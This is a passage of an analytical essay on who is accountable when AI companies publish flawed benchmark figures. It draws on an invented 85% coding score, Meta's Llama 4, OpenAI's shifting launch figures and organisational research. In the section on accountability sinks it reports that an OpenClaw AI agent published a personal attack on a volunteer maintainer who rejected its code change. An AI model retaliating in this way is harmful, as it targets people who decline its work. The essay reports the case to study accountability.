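Meta dissolved AGI Foundations later that year. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* reports that the company moved the unit's members to other teams after executives had criticised the unit over Llama 4's lukewarm reception. Capital Brief reported that Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to other projects under Alexandr Wang, the newly hired head of Meta's AI work. Al-Dahle became chief technology officer of Airbnb in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta's Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026).

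These reports are compatible with LeCun's account, but they do not show that Meta punished anyone for misreporting. Llama 4 was also a disappointing model, which is a common reason to reorganise a department. Employees who saw the unit lose its work could reasonably have concluded that Meta had punished it for a weak model. That conclusion would have given them a reason to seek better scores, but not to report them more accurately.

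Holding a whole unit responsible has some merit. Its members often know more about each other's work than an outsider can find out, and several of them may have kept quiet about a mistake. The threat of a shared penalty gives each of them a reason to stop a colleague's mistake from being published. Chief executives may also need to replace a team they no longer trust long before they can prove who did what.

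Once the figure is public, the same threat has the opposite effect, because an employee who finds the error can expect her whole team to suffer if she reports it, including people who had no part in it. If the invented company dissolved its research department over the 85% figure, it would punish engineers who worked on other benchmarks and might lose the analyst, who is the best witness. It would also leave the summary script in place for the next team to use.

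Executives need an inquiry to know what they are punishing when they penalise a whole unit, and penalising it without one is mostly a way to avoid finding out. Meta's executives would need to know who chose the experimental version for LMArena, who approved the sentence in the launch post, and who above them had seen it. LeCun's published remarks and Meta's statements from April 2025 include none of this information. In Bovens's terms, the unit may have faced consequences without anyone having to give an account.

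Zuckerberg also cannot settle the question of his own responsibility by penalising his staff. Someone else, such as Meta's board, would have to ask him about the launch date and the pressure on the team.

### Who approves safety conclusions

The leading developers have more formal procedures for decisions about dangerous capabilities. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, such as approving a release, requesting more tests or asking for stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on its legal obligations. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI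 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these roles may change.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that commitment through version 2.2, under which the chief executive and this officer made the final decision on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

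The policy now relies heavily on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of Anthropic's models together. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned committees, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the company's plans for models that reached a warning threshold.

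Approving a safety decision is different from vouching for the figures behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much such a decision can rest on judgement. On automated tests of chemical and biological skills, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model, and reported, "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which concerns help with developing new types of chemical or biological weapons. The statement is unsigned, so a reader who doubts it can write to the company but does not know who weighed the evidence.

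The same card states that all results come from the final version of the model, with its safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. A similar statement would have helped readers of the Llama 4 launch post. However, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and no named employee vouches for the statement the way a chief executive certifies a listed company's accounts.

These procedures would not have applied to the 85% figure either, because a coding score is not usually a safety conclusion. If the script had made the same error on a safety test, an advisory group could have recommended release based on the faulty number, and the chief executive could have approved the recommendation. Each could then have said that checking the count was someone else's job. To prevent that, the company would have to tell one of them before the decision that they were responsible for the check.

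## How responsibility is lost among many contributors

At least ten people contributed to the invented company's 85% result, from the research lead who chose the checkpoint to the president who called the model the best in the world. When the board questions them, each can truthfully point to somebody else. For example, the evaluation lead can say that the chief executive set his schedule, and the chief executive can say that she relied on his checks.

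### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government policy in so many ways that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official separately, by asking whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

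Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, defends this approach against the common excuse that someone else would have done the same. The analyst could use it, since any colleague in her place might have passed on the same table. But each colleague could use it too, so accepting it would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. In this case, it is easier to identify who sent out a table without a note about 40 missing tasks than to identify who misled the market.

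Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996, and also identified bugs and blaming the computer as barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four levels at which she found the problem. A company often has no single person responsible for every development decision. Separate groups write separate parts of a system, those parts depend on other software that may be unreliable, and hardware failures can be hard to tell from faults in the code.

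All four levels appear in the invented case. Nobody oversaw the whole path from the log to the chart. Different people wrote the grading program and the summary script, and the script depended on what the harness recorded. The script's rule on unfinished tasks was also based on a guess about hardware faults.

Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning adds more contributors, because developers build on models and toolkits that other organisations release for general use. When such a component causes harm in a particular application, the fault may lie with its maker for not explaining what it was suitable for, or with the user for not asking. Responsibility for the script likewise depends partly on whether its author wrote at the top that it drops unfinished tasks.

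Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. This is plausible for an evaluation figure, provided the company keeps its logs and old versions of its scripts.

### Unknown culprits and missing culprits

People use the phrase "many hands" for two problems. In one, a person did wrong but nobody can find out who it was. ISRF's *Professor Martin van Hees*, a research funder's page about one of that philosopher's projects, says that the responsible individuals exist but the evidence is too hard to gather for others to identify them easily. The analyst could become one of these individuals. If the log is gone and she says nothing, the board will see a table that anyone on her team could have filled in. She is just as much to blame as if the log had survived, but the board does not know to question her.

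In other cases investigators know exactly what everyone did and still find nobody who deserves much blame. This is closer to the problem that van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) define in *The Problem of Many Hands* as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a stricter definition from a later book by van de Poel and others, under which the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can.

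The invented case would produce such a gap if the analyst had never looked at the log and had copied 85% into the table in good faith. The script's author made a choice that was sensible for another benchmark. The evaluation lead checked the most surprising figures first and ran out of time, and the designer used the company's usual axis. None of them would have done anything that justified more than a mild reprimand, yet a customer would still have bought the wrong model.

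Thompson thinks that many organisational failures fall between these extremes. Investigators can find individuals who made mistakes, but the mistakes add up to much less than the harm. He suggests also asking who had the knowledge and power to change how the organisation worked but failed to do so. In the altered case, the answer is whoever decided that one person could check thirty benchmarks in an afternoon. The answer may not be one person, because many people shape a process over the years, and those who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it. Thompson therefore wants people to be appointed in advance to oversee their organisation's processes, so that someone is answerable for the next failure.

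Better records would expose an analyst who kept quiet, but they would not help in the altered case, where the board already knows what happened and the fault is in how the company divided the work.

Investigators may also choose not to name anyone. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of people at fault would have split the commission. A company might make the same choice to get honest answers from its engineers. That is defensible if the aim is to fix the script, but the company then needs another way to hold people accountable.

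### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how little outsiders can learn about who is behind a change to a published figure. Several figures in the launch post changed within hours, and some then changed again. According to Fortune, different research teams at OpenAI calculate the results of different evaluations and report them to a central team, which publishes them.

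| Figure in the launch post | First archived copy, 2:23 pm | Copies from about 5:20 pm | The next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

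For a time, these changes made Astra look better against other models. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics rose from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. Sol's hallucination rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first copy and 4.7 times in the later ones, before the ratio returned to 2.9. By restoring the 4.2% rate, OpenAI in effect withdrew the lower rate it had put in the post that afternoon.

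Other changes favoured Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller.

An OpenAI spokesperson described the changes as fixes and told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch because the test conditions are still changing.

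Noise alone does not easily explain the hallucination rates. If OpenAI had run the test a third time, both models would have been unlikely to return to exactly their original figures. Somebody probably replaced the first set of results, and somebody later put it back. Noise in OpenAI's own runs is also unlikely to explain the changes to Fable 5.1's score, because Fortune reports that the company usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. An employee may have used a different leaderboard, or a row for a different setting.

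Fortune's report does not establish manipulation. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. That gives OpenAI a motive and an opportunity, but it is not evidence of what its staff did. OpenAI would also have had little reason to raise Anthropic's healthcare scores if it were trying to make its own model look better.

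The ExploitBench figure shows most clearly how responsibility could get lost. OpenAI told Fortune that it might change the figure back to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol. The team that ran the test presumably knew the level, and the central team needed to know it to decide whether the score belonged in the post. If nobody had told either team that this detail mattered, both may have done their jobs as they understood them, but if one team reported it and a colleague ignored it, that colleague is at fault. OpenAI could probably find out which happened from its messages and the post's editing history, but readers cannot, and so far they have only an unnamed spokesperson's general explanation.

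### Waiting for somebody else to act

When many people contribute to a report, it is harder to assign responsibility for an error, and the error can be more likely to go uncorrected. People tend to feel less obliged to act when they know others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by John Darley and Bibb Latané, provides the classic evidence. Darley and Latané told New York University students that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn, he began to stammer and choke, and asked for help. His voice and all the others were recordings, so each session had only one real participant. Darley and Latané varied how many people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to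 leave the room and report the emergency.

| People the student believed were taking part | Students tested | Students who sought help before the seizure ended |
|---|---|---|
| The student and the victim | 13 | 85% |
| The student, the victim and one other | 26 | 62% |
| The student, the victim and four others | 13 | 31% |

The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still unable to decide whether to help, rather than having decided against it.

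However, the experiment measured what each individual did, and a victim needs only one helper. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two people at 62% each, it is 86%. Both figures are close to the 85% for a lone bystander, so on these results extra bystanders barely change the victim's chance of getting help.

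Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

Colleagues who receive a results table usually cannot see an error until they check, and cannot tell who else has checked. They are more like the students who heard the voice on the intercom than like bystanders at a street fight, who can see both the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. Unlike the students, though, the colleagues know one another and can ask, and checking may be part of their jobs.

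Those jobs can also encourage people to leave a problem to others. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, describe how engineers may expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to assess the wider effects of an AI product, while managers may see their duty as producing revenue and good products. The social scientists and ethicists a company asks to consider those effects may have no real say. Schiff and colleagues draw this from earlier research and did not survey such employees. In the invented company, the designer could similarly assume that the researchers had checked the comparison, while the researchers could assume that the communications department would check the chart.

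### Why extra checkers may add little

Colleagues can leave an error unchecked even when they all want someone to catch it. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a task, but each would rather somebody else did it.

Suppose N people receive a table with an error in it. Catching the error is worth b to each of them. Anyone who checks gives up c, which is less than b, and is certain to find the error. Let q be the chance that any one person does not check.

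A person who checks gets b − c. A person who does not check gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 people checks, so she can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)), where q is the chance that any one person does not check. If everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing it, these two amounts must be equal, which gives q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody checks is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

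If checking costs a tenth of what a caught error is worth, so that c/b is 0.1, the results are:

| People who could check | Chance that any one of them checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

One person working alone would always check, because the benefit (b) exceeds the burden (c). As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards a limit of c/b, here 10%. A tight deadline increases the burden of checking. If this raises c/b to 0.3, the chance that none of five people checks goes from 5.6% to 22%.

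A manager who adds reviewers is probably making a more hopeful calculation. If five reviewers each catch 70% of errors, and their misses are independent, the probability that an error gets past all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

That figure assumes all five always check. If each checked only 44% of the time, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and caught 70% of errors when checking, each would have about a 31% chance of catching any given error. About 16% of errors would then get past all five.

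It also assumes that the reviewers do not all miss the same errors. In the invented case, five people could have studied the results table without learning about the 40 missing tasks. Suppose 15% of errors do not show in the table, and each reviewer still misses 30% of errors overall. Even if all five check every time, slightly more than 15% of errors will get past them, about 60 times as many as if their misses were independent. A sixth reviewer with the same table would catch almost none of these errors, but one with the log might catch most of them.

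The volunteer's dilemma also makes the doubtful assumptions that people decide separately and have the same amount at stake. Colleagues can agree that one of them will check, which removes the risk that nobody will. Their stakes also differ. The evaluation lead might lose his job over a false figure, while a designer in another department may never hear that it was wrong.

### A report that most reviewers would refuse

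Even if everyone checks carefully and votes honestly, a group can approve a report that most of its members would reject. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to publish a chart, and agree to publish it only if the number is correct and the comparison with the rival is fair.

| Reviewer | Is the number correct? | Is the comparison fair? | Should the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
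| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group refuses the report by two to one if its members vote on it as a whole, but publishes it if they vote point by point, because they find the number correct by two to one and the comparison fair by two to one.

In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List gives a stricter legal example in which a court decides three questions by majority vote and can find a defendant liable although all three judges think he is not. The same can happen with the chart if the reviewers must also decide whether the results support its headline. If each reviewer objects to a different one of the three points, every point passes by two to one, and the company publishes a chart that all three reviewers would reject.

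A company can decide to publish an evaluation result without a formal vote. The evaluation team might approve the number and a product team might approve the comparison, while nobody asks either team whether the company should publish the result.

In the example with two points, B and C can say that they were against publishing, and A can say that she answered both questions honestly. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, deny that this always clears people like B and C. To stop the report, B could have voted against the number even though she believed it was correct. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so B shares responsibility for the report because she did not use it.

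That is a lot to ask in a review of facts, where A and C need B's honest opinion of the number. B should instead have told them that she would reject the report as a whole, and asked for a vote on that. If the company's procedure didn't allow this, whoever designed it should explain why.

Braham and van Hees also prove that no procedure for combining individual decisions can guarantee three things at once: that no single person can dictate the outcome, that someone is responsible for every feature of it, and that all the responsible people are responsible for the same features. They would give up the third. This seems right for a published figure, since the analyst can answer for the missing note, the designer for the shortened axis, and the president for his claim to the journalists. The board then has to compare different faults, which is harder than dividing the blame equally.

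### Whether the company itself is responsible

List, drawing on his work with Philip Pettit, argues that when a report goes out against the wishes of most reviewers, it can be literally true that the company published it, and the company can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, a group must meet the same conditions as a person. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control what it does. A crowd of strangers in a town centre is likely to fail all of these conditions. A company can meet them through its procedures, for example by having a committee that can stop a launch on ethical grounds.

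The invented company had access to the relevant information because its log recorded the 40 unfinished tasks, even though its chief executive did not know about them. It could also have published a different figure. If its procedures allowed it to consider whether a claim was honest and act on the answer, it meets List's conditions.

One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the ferry's operator, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the scale of the harm. List accepts that the wish to avoid such gaps does not prove that companies can be responsible, since some harms may be nobody's fault. His case depends on whether a company meets the conditions for responsibility. He also suggests that governments could refuse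 a licence to a powerful organisation that cannot show that it meets them.

Thompson is less concerned with whether a company is a moral agent. Either way, a court can fine it and individual members feel the effects. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

In List's view, members are also individually responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily acted for the company, authorised what it did or designed the way it works. So even if the company accepts responsibility for the 85% figure, the board should question the analyst and the chief executive.

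### Arrangements with nobody to answer

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls an arrangement that absorbs blame in this way an "accountability sink". A passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can complain to the gate agent, who did not make the airline's policy and cannot change it. A customer who complains about the 85% score may have the same experience if a support agent replies that it came from the company's standard evaluation process.

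In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues use Davies's idea and argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, identified 20 conditions that can have this effect, and turned each into a question. The questions include whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for a harmful outcome, and whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene. The invented evaluation lead was formally responsible for the figures but could not move the launch date.

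Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks with little human involvement. After a volunteer who maintained a popular programming library rejected a code change proposed by an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent remained unidentified for over a week. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

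Their claim concerns only what people can achieve while the arrangement stays as it is. If a forum could hold nobody in the arrangement to account, then more effort within it will not help, almost by definition. The point is still useful to a company that responds to a false figure by telling everyone to be more careful. If ten people each leave the count to somebody else, they may keep doing so even when they take more care with their own work.

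Nguyen and colleagues allow that changing the arrangement may restore accountability. They reserve the strongest form of their claim for conditions that no reform could remove, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. In those cases, people can only make someone else liable or restrict the system's use. They place diffusion of responsibility inside an organisation at the opposite end of their scale, and say that clear allocation of responsibility, combined with tracking, may resolve it. By their account, then, the 85% is among the easier cases. The company could make the evaluation lead answerable for the figures and give him enough time to check them and the power to hold one back.

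An engineer said in an interview that in traditional software it is clear which line of a file caused a problem, but faults in AI systems are much harder to trace. The summary script is traditional software, and anyone who opens it can find the line that drops unfinished tasks. Tracing the error would be harder if a chain of AI agents had run the tests, counted the passes and drawn the chart, but whoever delegated the work to them would still be accountable for it.

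The study gives little evidence of how often real companies end up in these arrangements or leave them. Nguyen and colleagues collected the interviews for a broader project, and one of them coded all 27. They acknowledge that OpenClaw may show so many of the conditions partly because it is unusually autonomous. They did not follow any organisation that tried to reassign responsibility, so their view that this can work inside a company is plausible but untested in the study.

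Some people also benefit when nobody is accountable. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that organisations can exploit a lack of accountability as a strategic resource. If the 85% figure is bringing in customers, the invented company's executives have a commercial reason not to appoint someone whose first task might be to withdraw it. The staff who produced the figure may not push for the appointment either, since the appointee would begin by questioning them.

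## Why reporting flaws persist in organisations

In the invented case, the false 85% stays public for weeks, although the analyst knows it is wrong and anyone who opens the log could find out. Researchers have described four ways a flaw can last that long without anyone hiding it: people pass on conclusions without the evidence, get used to exceptions, have reasons to keep quiet, or follow a practice that no company wants to be the first to drop.

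### Conclusions without the evidence

Suppose the company also tests whether its model can break into a simulated computer network. Under its safety policy, a success rate of 40% or more triggers stronger safeguards. The model makes 40 attempts and succeeds 13 times.

| Speaker | Listener | Statement | What the listener does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Evaluation lead | "13 of 40, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 48%" | The records of each attempt |
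| Evaluation lead | Safety committee | "33%" | The number of attempts and the interval |
| Safety committee | Chief executive | "Below the 40% threshold" | How far below |
| Chief executive | The public | "Safe" | The test, the rate and the threshold |

The lead's 33% is a fair rounding of 32.5%. The committee's statement is true of the measured rate, which is enough if the policy refers to that rate. The committee could not have justifiably said that the model's true rate is below 40%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 40% would still succeed 13 times or fewer in about 21% of such tests. To bring the top of the interval below 40% at the same success rate, the company would need about 165 attempts, four times as many.

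None of this supports the chief executive's description of the model as "safe". The company uses the threshold to decide when to add safeguards, and a model just below it can still do harm. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 32.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in over five independent attempts is 1 − 0.675⁵, or 86%. The engineers tested only one kind of attack.

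In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) called this process uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The people who receive it cannot check it, so they have to decide how far to trust the person who drew it. In the example, the evaluation lead has more influence over the release than his rank suggests, because everyone above him works from his "33%".

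The idea has lasted well. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues found in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* that scholars still use the book's concepts, although it grew out of the industrial firms of the 1950s. This shows that the book is influential, but not how often people lose important doubts in this way.

There is more direct evidence about why analysts leave out doubts. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019) cites earlier research suggesting that analysts prefer to express uncertainty in words because they fear readers will misinterpret numbers, while decision makers typically prefer precise figures. It also quotes a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office as saying, "You can't give the client a bound". *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that some experts think a stated margin of error implies more precision than they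 have. If they omit the margin, readers have to guess how strong the evidence is.

Managers can also unintentionally discourage staff from assessing uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) argues that most organisations do not seriously use such assessments in their decisions, so staff see little point in producing them. In AI research, the review *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) found little guidance on how the uncertainty recorded in audits and validation evidence should affect the conditions for deploying a system.

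No organisation could work without some uncertainty absorption. The chief executive cannot read 40 transcripts for every test, and she has to decide whether to release the model even if the interval is wide. So it would be unfair to criticise the lead merely for summarising. But he could have written "13 of 40, too few to rule out a rate above the threshold", which takes a few seconds to read and would have changed the committee's discussion.

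### What NASA accepted before Challenger

Repetition can also make a flaw look normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years of decisions that preceded the Challenger accident, and her book about them popularised the term "normalization of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The term describes how people gradually come to treat a departure from a standard as acceptable because nothing bad has yet followed.

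The design of the shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for any hot-gas damage to the rubber seals in their joints. The presidential commission's record of earlier flights shows how far NASA and its contractor moved from that standard. These were some of the main steps:

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What they then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary seal | Flying on after work on the putty that shielded the seals |
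| February 1984 | Erosion had returned | Limited erosion, because tests suggested that a seal would hold with more |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary seals on the coldest launch so far | A leak past the first seal, since such cold seemed unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | A primary seal had burned through and its backup had eroded | Damage to the backup as well, under a launch restriction that NASA waived for each later flight |

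In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with Columbia, Vaughan explains why each decision made sense to the people who made it. The evidence was often mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Some warnings were weak because the circumstances were so unusual. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the seals were behaving as predicted. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

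The invented company's summary script could have a similar history. On its first benchmark it drops two tasks because a machine crashed, and nobody objects. A few months later it drops seven, including one that the model failed to finish in time. By the time it drops 40, the team is used to seeing exclusions in the log, and the original reason for them no longer applies.

NASA's four-stage Flight Readiness Review did not stop this slide, although it was formal, adversarial and open to everyone. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, obscured how serious a problem was. She distinguishes this from people hiding bad news. Everyone at NASA knew that the seals suffered damage, but reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis of what it meant, so they tended to ratify the previous review.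 NASA's safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel inspected too rarely to make up for this.

If a safety committee at an AI company got all its results from the evaluation team and could not rerun the tests, it would see only what the team thought worth including, however hard its members questioned the team.

The loss of Columbia in 2003 seems to confirm Vaughan's account. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. After the Challenger accident, NASA had moved some of the managers responsible for flawed decisions to other posts and others had retired early, yet the pattern returned under their successors. However, Columbia is not a clean test of Vaughan's account, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had called for. The Columbia investigation was also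 not an independent check on her theory, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

Critics can reasonably ask whether this excuses managers. The presidential commission put much more emphasis on managers' failures, finding that they tended to solve problems internally instead of reporting them upwards, and that they took greater risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws on a study of more than 500 disasters, which it attributes to the concealment of risk information. It says that NASA's management ignored data linking seal damage to cold.

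Vaughan better explains the years of launches, when managers and engineers openly discussed the damage and agreed to keep flying. Her account explains the last evening less well, because the engineers' advice not to launch was firm and unusual, even if their charts may have been poor, and the managers who overruled it had a choice. Her account also extends responsibility higher up. The Columbia board, whose analysis she helped to write, told the White House and Congress to accept their part in the accident because their decisions had strained NASA's budget and schedule. A manager who follows his organisation's normal standards may still have to explain why he did not question them.

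### Rewards and silence

The hypothetical analyst knew the figure was wrong and had not grown used to such errors. She still kept quiet, and her company may have given her a reason to.

The management scholar Steven Kerr argued in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) that organisations often reward something other than what they say they want. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Kerr relied mostly on examples, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

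Suppose the analyst will receive a $10,000 bonus if the model beats its rival, but would lose $20,000 in pay and prospects if someone traced the missing note to her. She gets nothing if she speaks up, and can expect $10,000 − $20,000p if she keeps quiet, where p is the chance that someone traces the note to her. On money alone, she does better by keeping quiet whenever p is below 50%. If the company paid $5,000 to anyone who reported an error, the break-even point would fall to 25%.

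Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that such arrangements can be sensible, because organisations often have to pursue two contradictory goals at once. An AI company needs both strong models and accurate reports. It might pay bonuses for strong models and rely on its researchers' professional standards for accuracy. This is a fair defence of the bonuses, but it depends on those standards being strong enough to withstand the financial incentive. The company could test this by checking whether anyone on a team with a bonus at stake ever reports a lower score than the first one they obtained.

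Employees also keep quiet when no bonus is involved. *Sounds of Silence*, by the management scholars Morrison and Milliken, traces this partly to managers' fear of criticism, especially from subordinates, and partly to unspoken beliefs, such as that managers know best and that agreement is a sign of health. Staff conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Senior managers hear no objections and may take this for consensus, so they have no reason to look for the problem. Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in organisations with many levels of management and in those in highly competitive markets.

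In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin argue that silence can make sense to employees who fear that a manager will react badly and make it harder for them to work there. They interviewed 40 full-time employees, 85% of whom had kept silent about a problem at work, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

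That is 34 people. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 93%. More importantly, the figure covers anyone who had ever felt unable to raise a concern, so it does not show that they kept quiet about most problems or about serious ones.

Employees can also overestimate the risk of speaking up, as Morrison and Milliken acknowledge. If an employee criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may assume that the criticism was the reason and spread the story, whether or not it is true. So the analyst's silence would not prove that her managers punish bad news. They may have welcomed it from the last three people who brought it, without anyone else hearing about it.

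Studies of AI staff describe similar pressures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who work on issues such as AI fairness, transparency and safety. In some of the earlier studies, companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Under that instruction, an employee who finds a bias nobody has complained about gets more work and no credit for finding it.

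Practice has since become more formal. Some companies now include documentation quality in employees' performance targets, which gives staff a direct reason to write down what they know. But Deng and colleagues also found that it is often unclear who owns the documentation, that staff struggle to keep it current as models change, and that some fear it will become a box-ticking exercise.

Very little of this research clearly comes from inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues' overview breaks the 161 studies down by country and method but does not say how many took place at such companies. Most relied on interviews, in which people describe their own conduct. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, where several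 leading developers are based. The older theories come from industrial firms, a space agency and employees in a mix of industries. They suggest what to look for at OpenAI or Anthropic but are not evidence that it happens there.

### A benchmark that nobody drops first

A company could report a flawed figure because its rivals do, even if its summaries are careful, its reviewers are alert and its staff speak up. Buyers compare models on the benchmarks that every developer publishes. If one developer leaves a familiar benchmark out of its launch chart, readers may suspect a poor score.

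Companies may all keep reporting an old benchmark even when they would all prefer a better one, because each gains from switching only if the others switch too. Suppose a company gains 2 units from reporting the same benchmark as everyone else, 3 if all companies switch to the better one, and nothing if it switches and any rival does not. It should switch only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is above two-thirds. With five rivals that decide independently and are equally likely to switch, each would have to be more than 92% likely to do so.

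SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults, looks like such a case. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a corrected version of an older benchmark, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers came to report scores on it routinely in launch posts, even as they changed the conditions under which they ran it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

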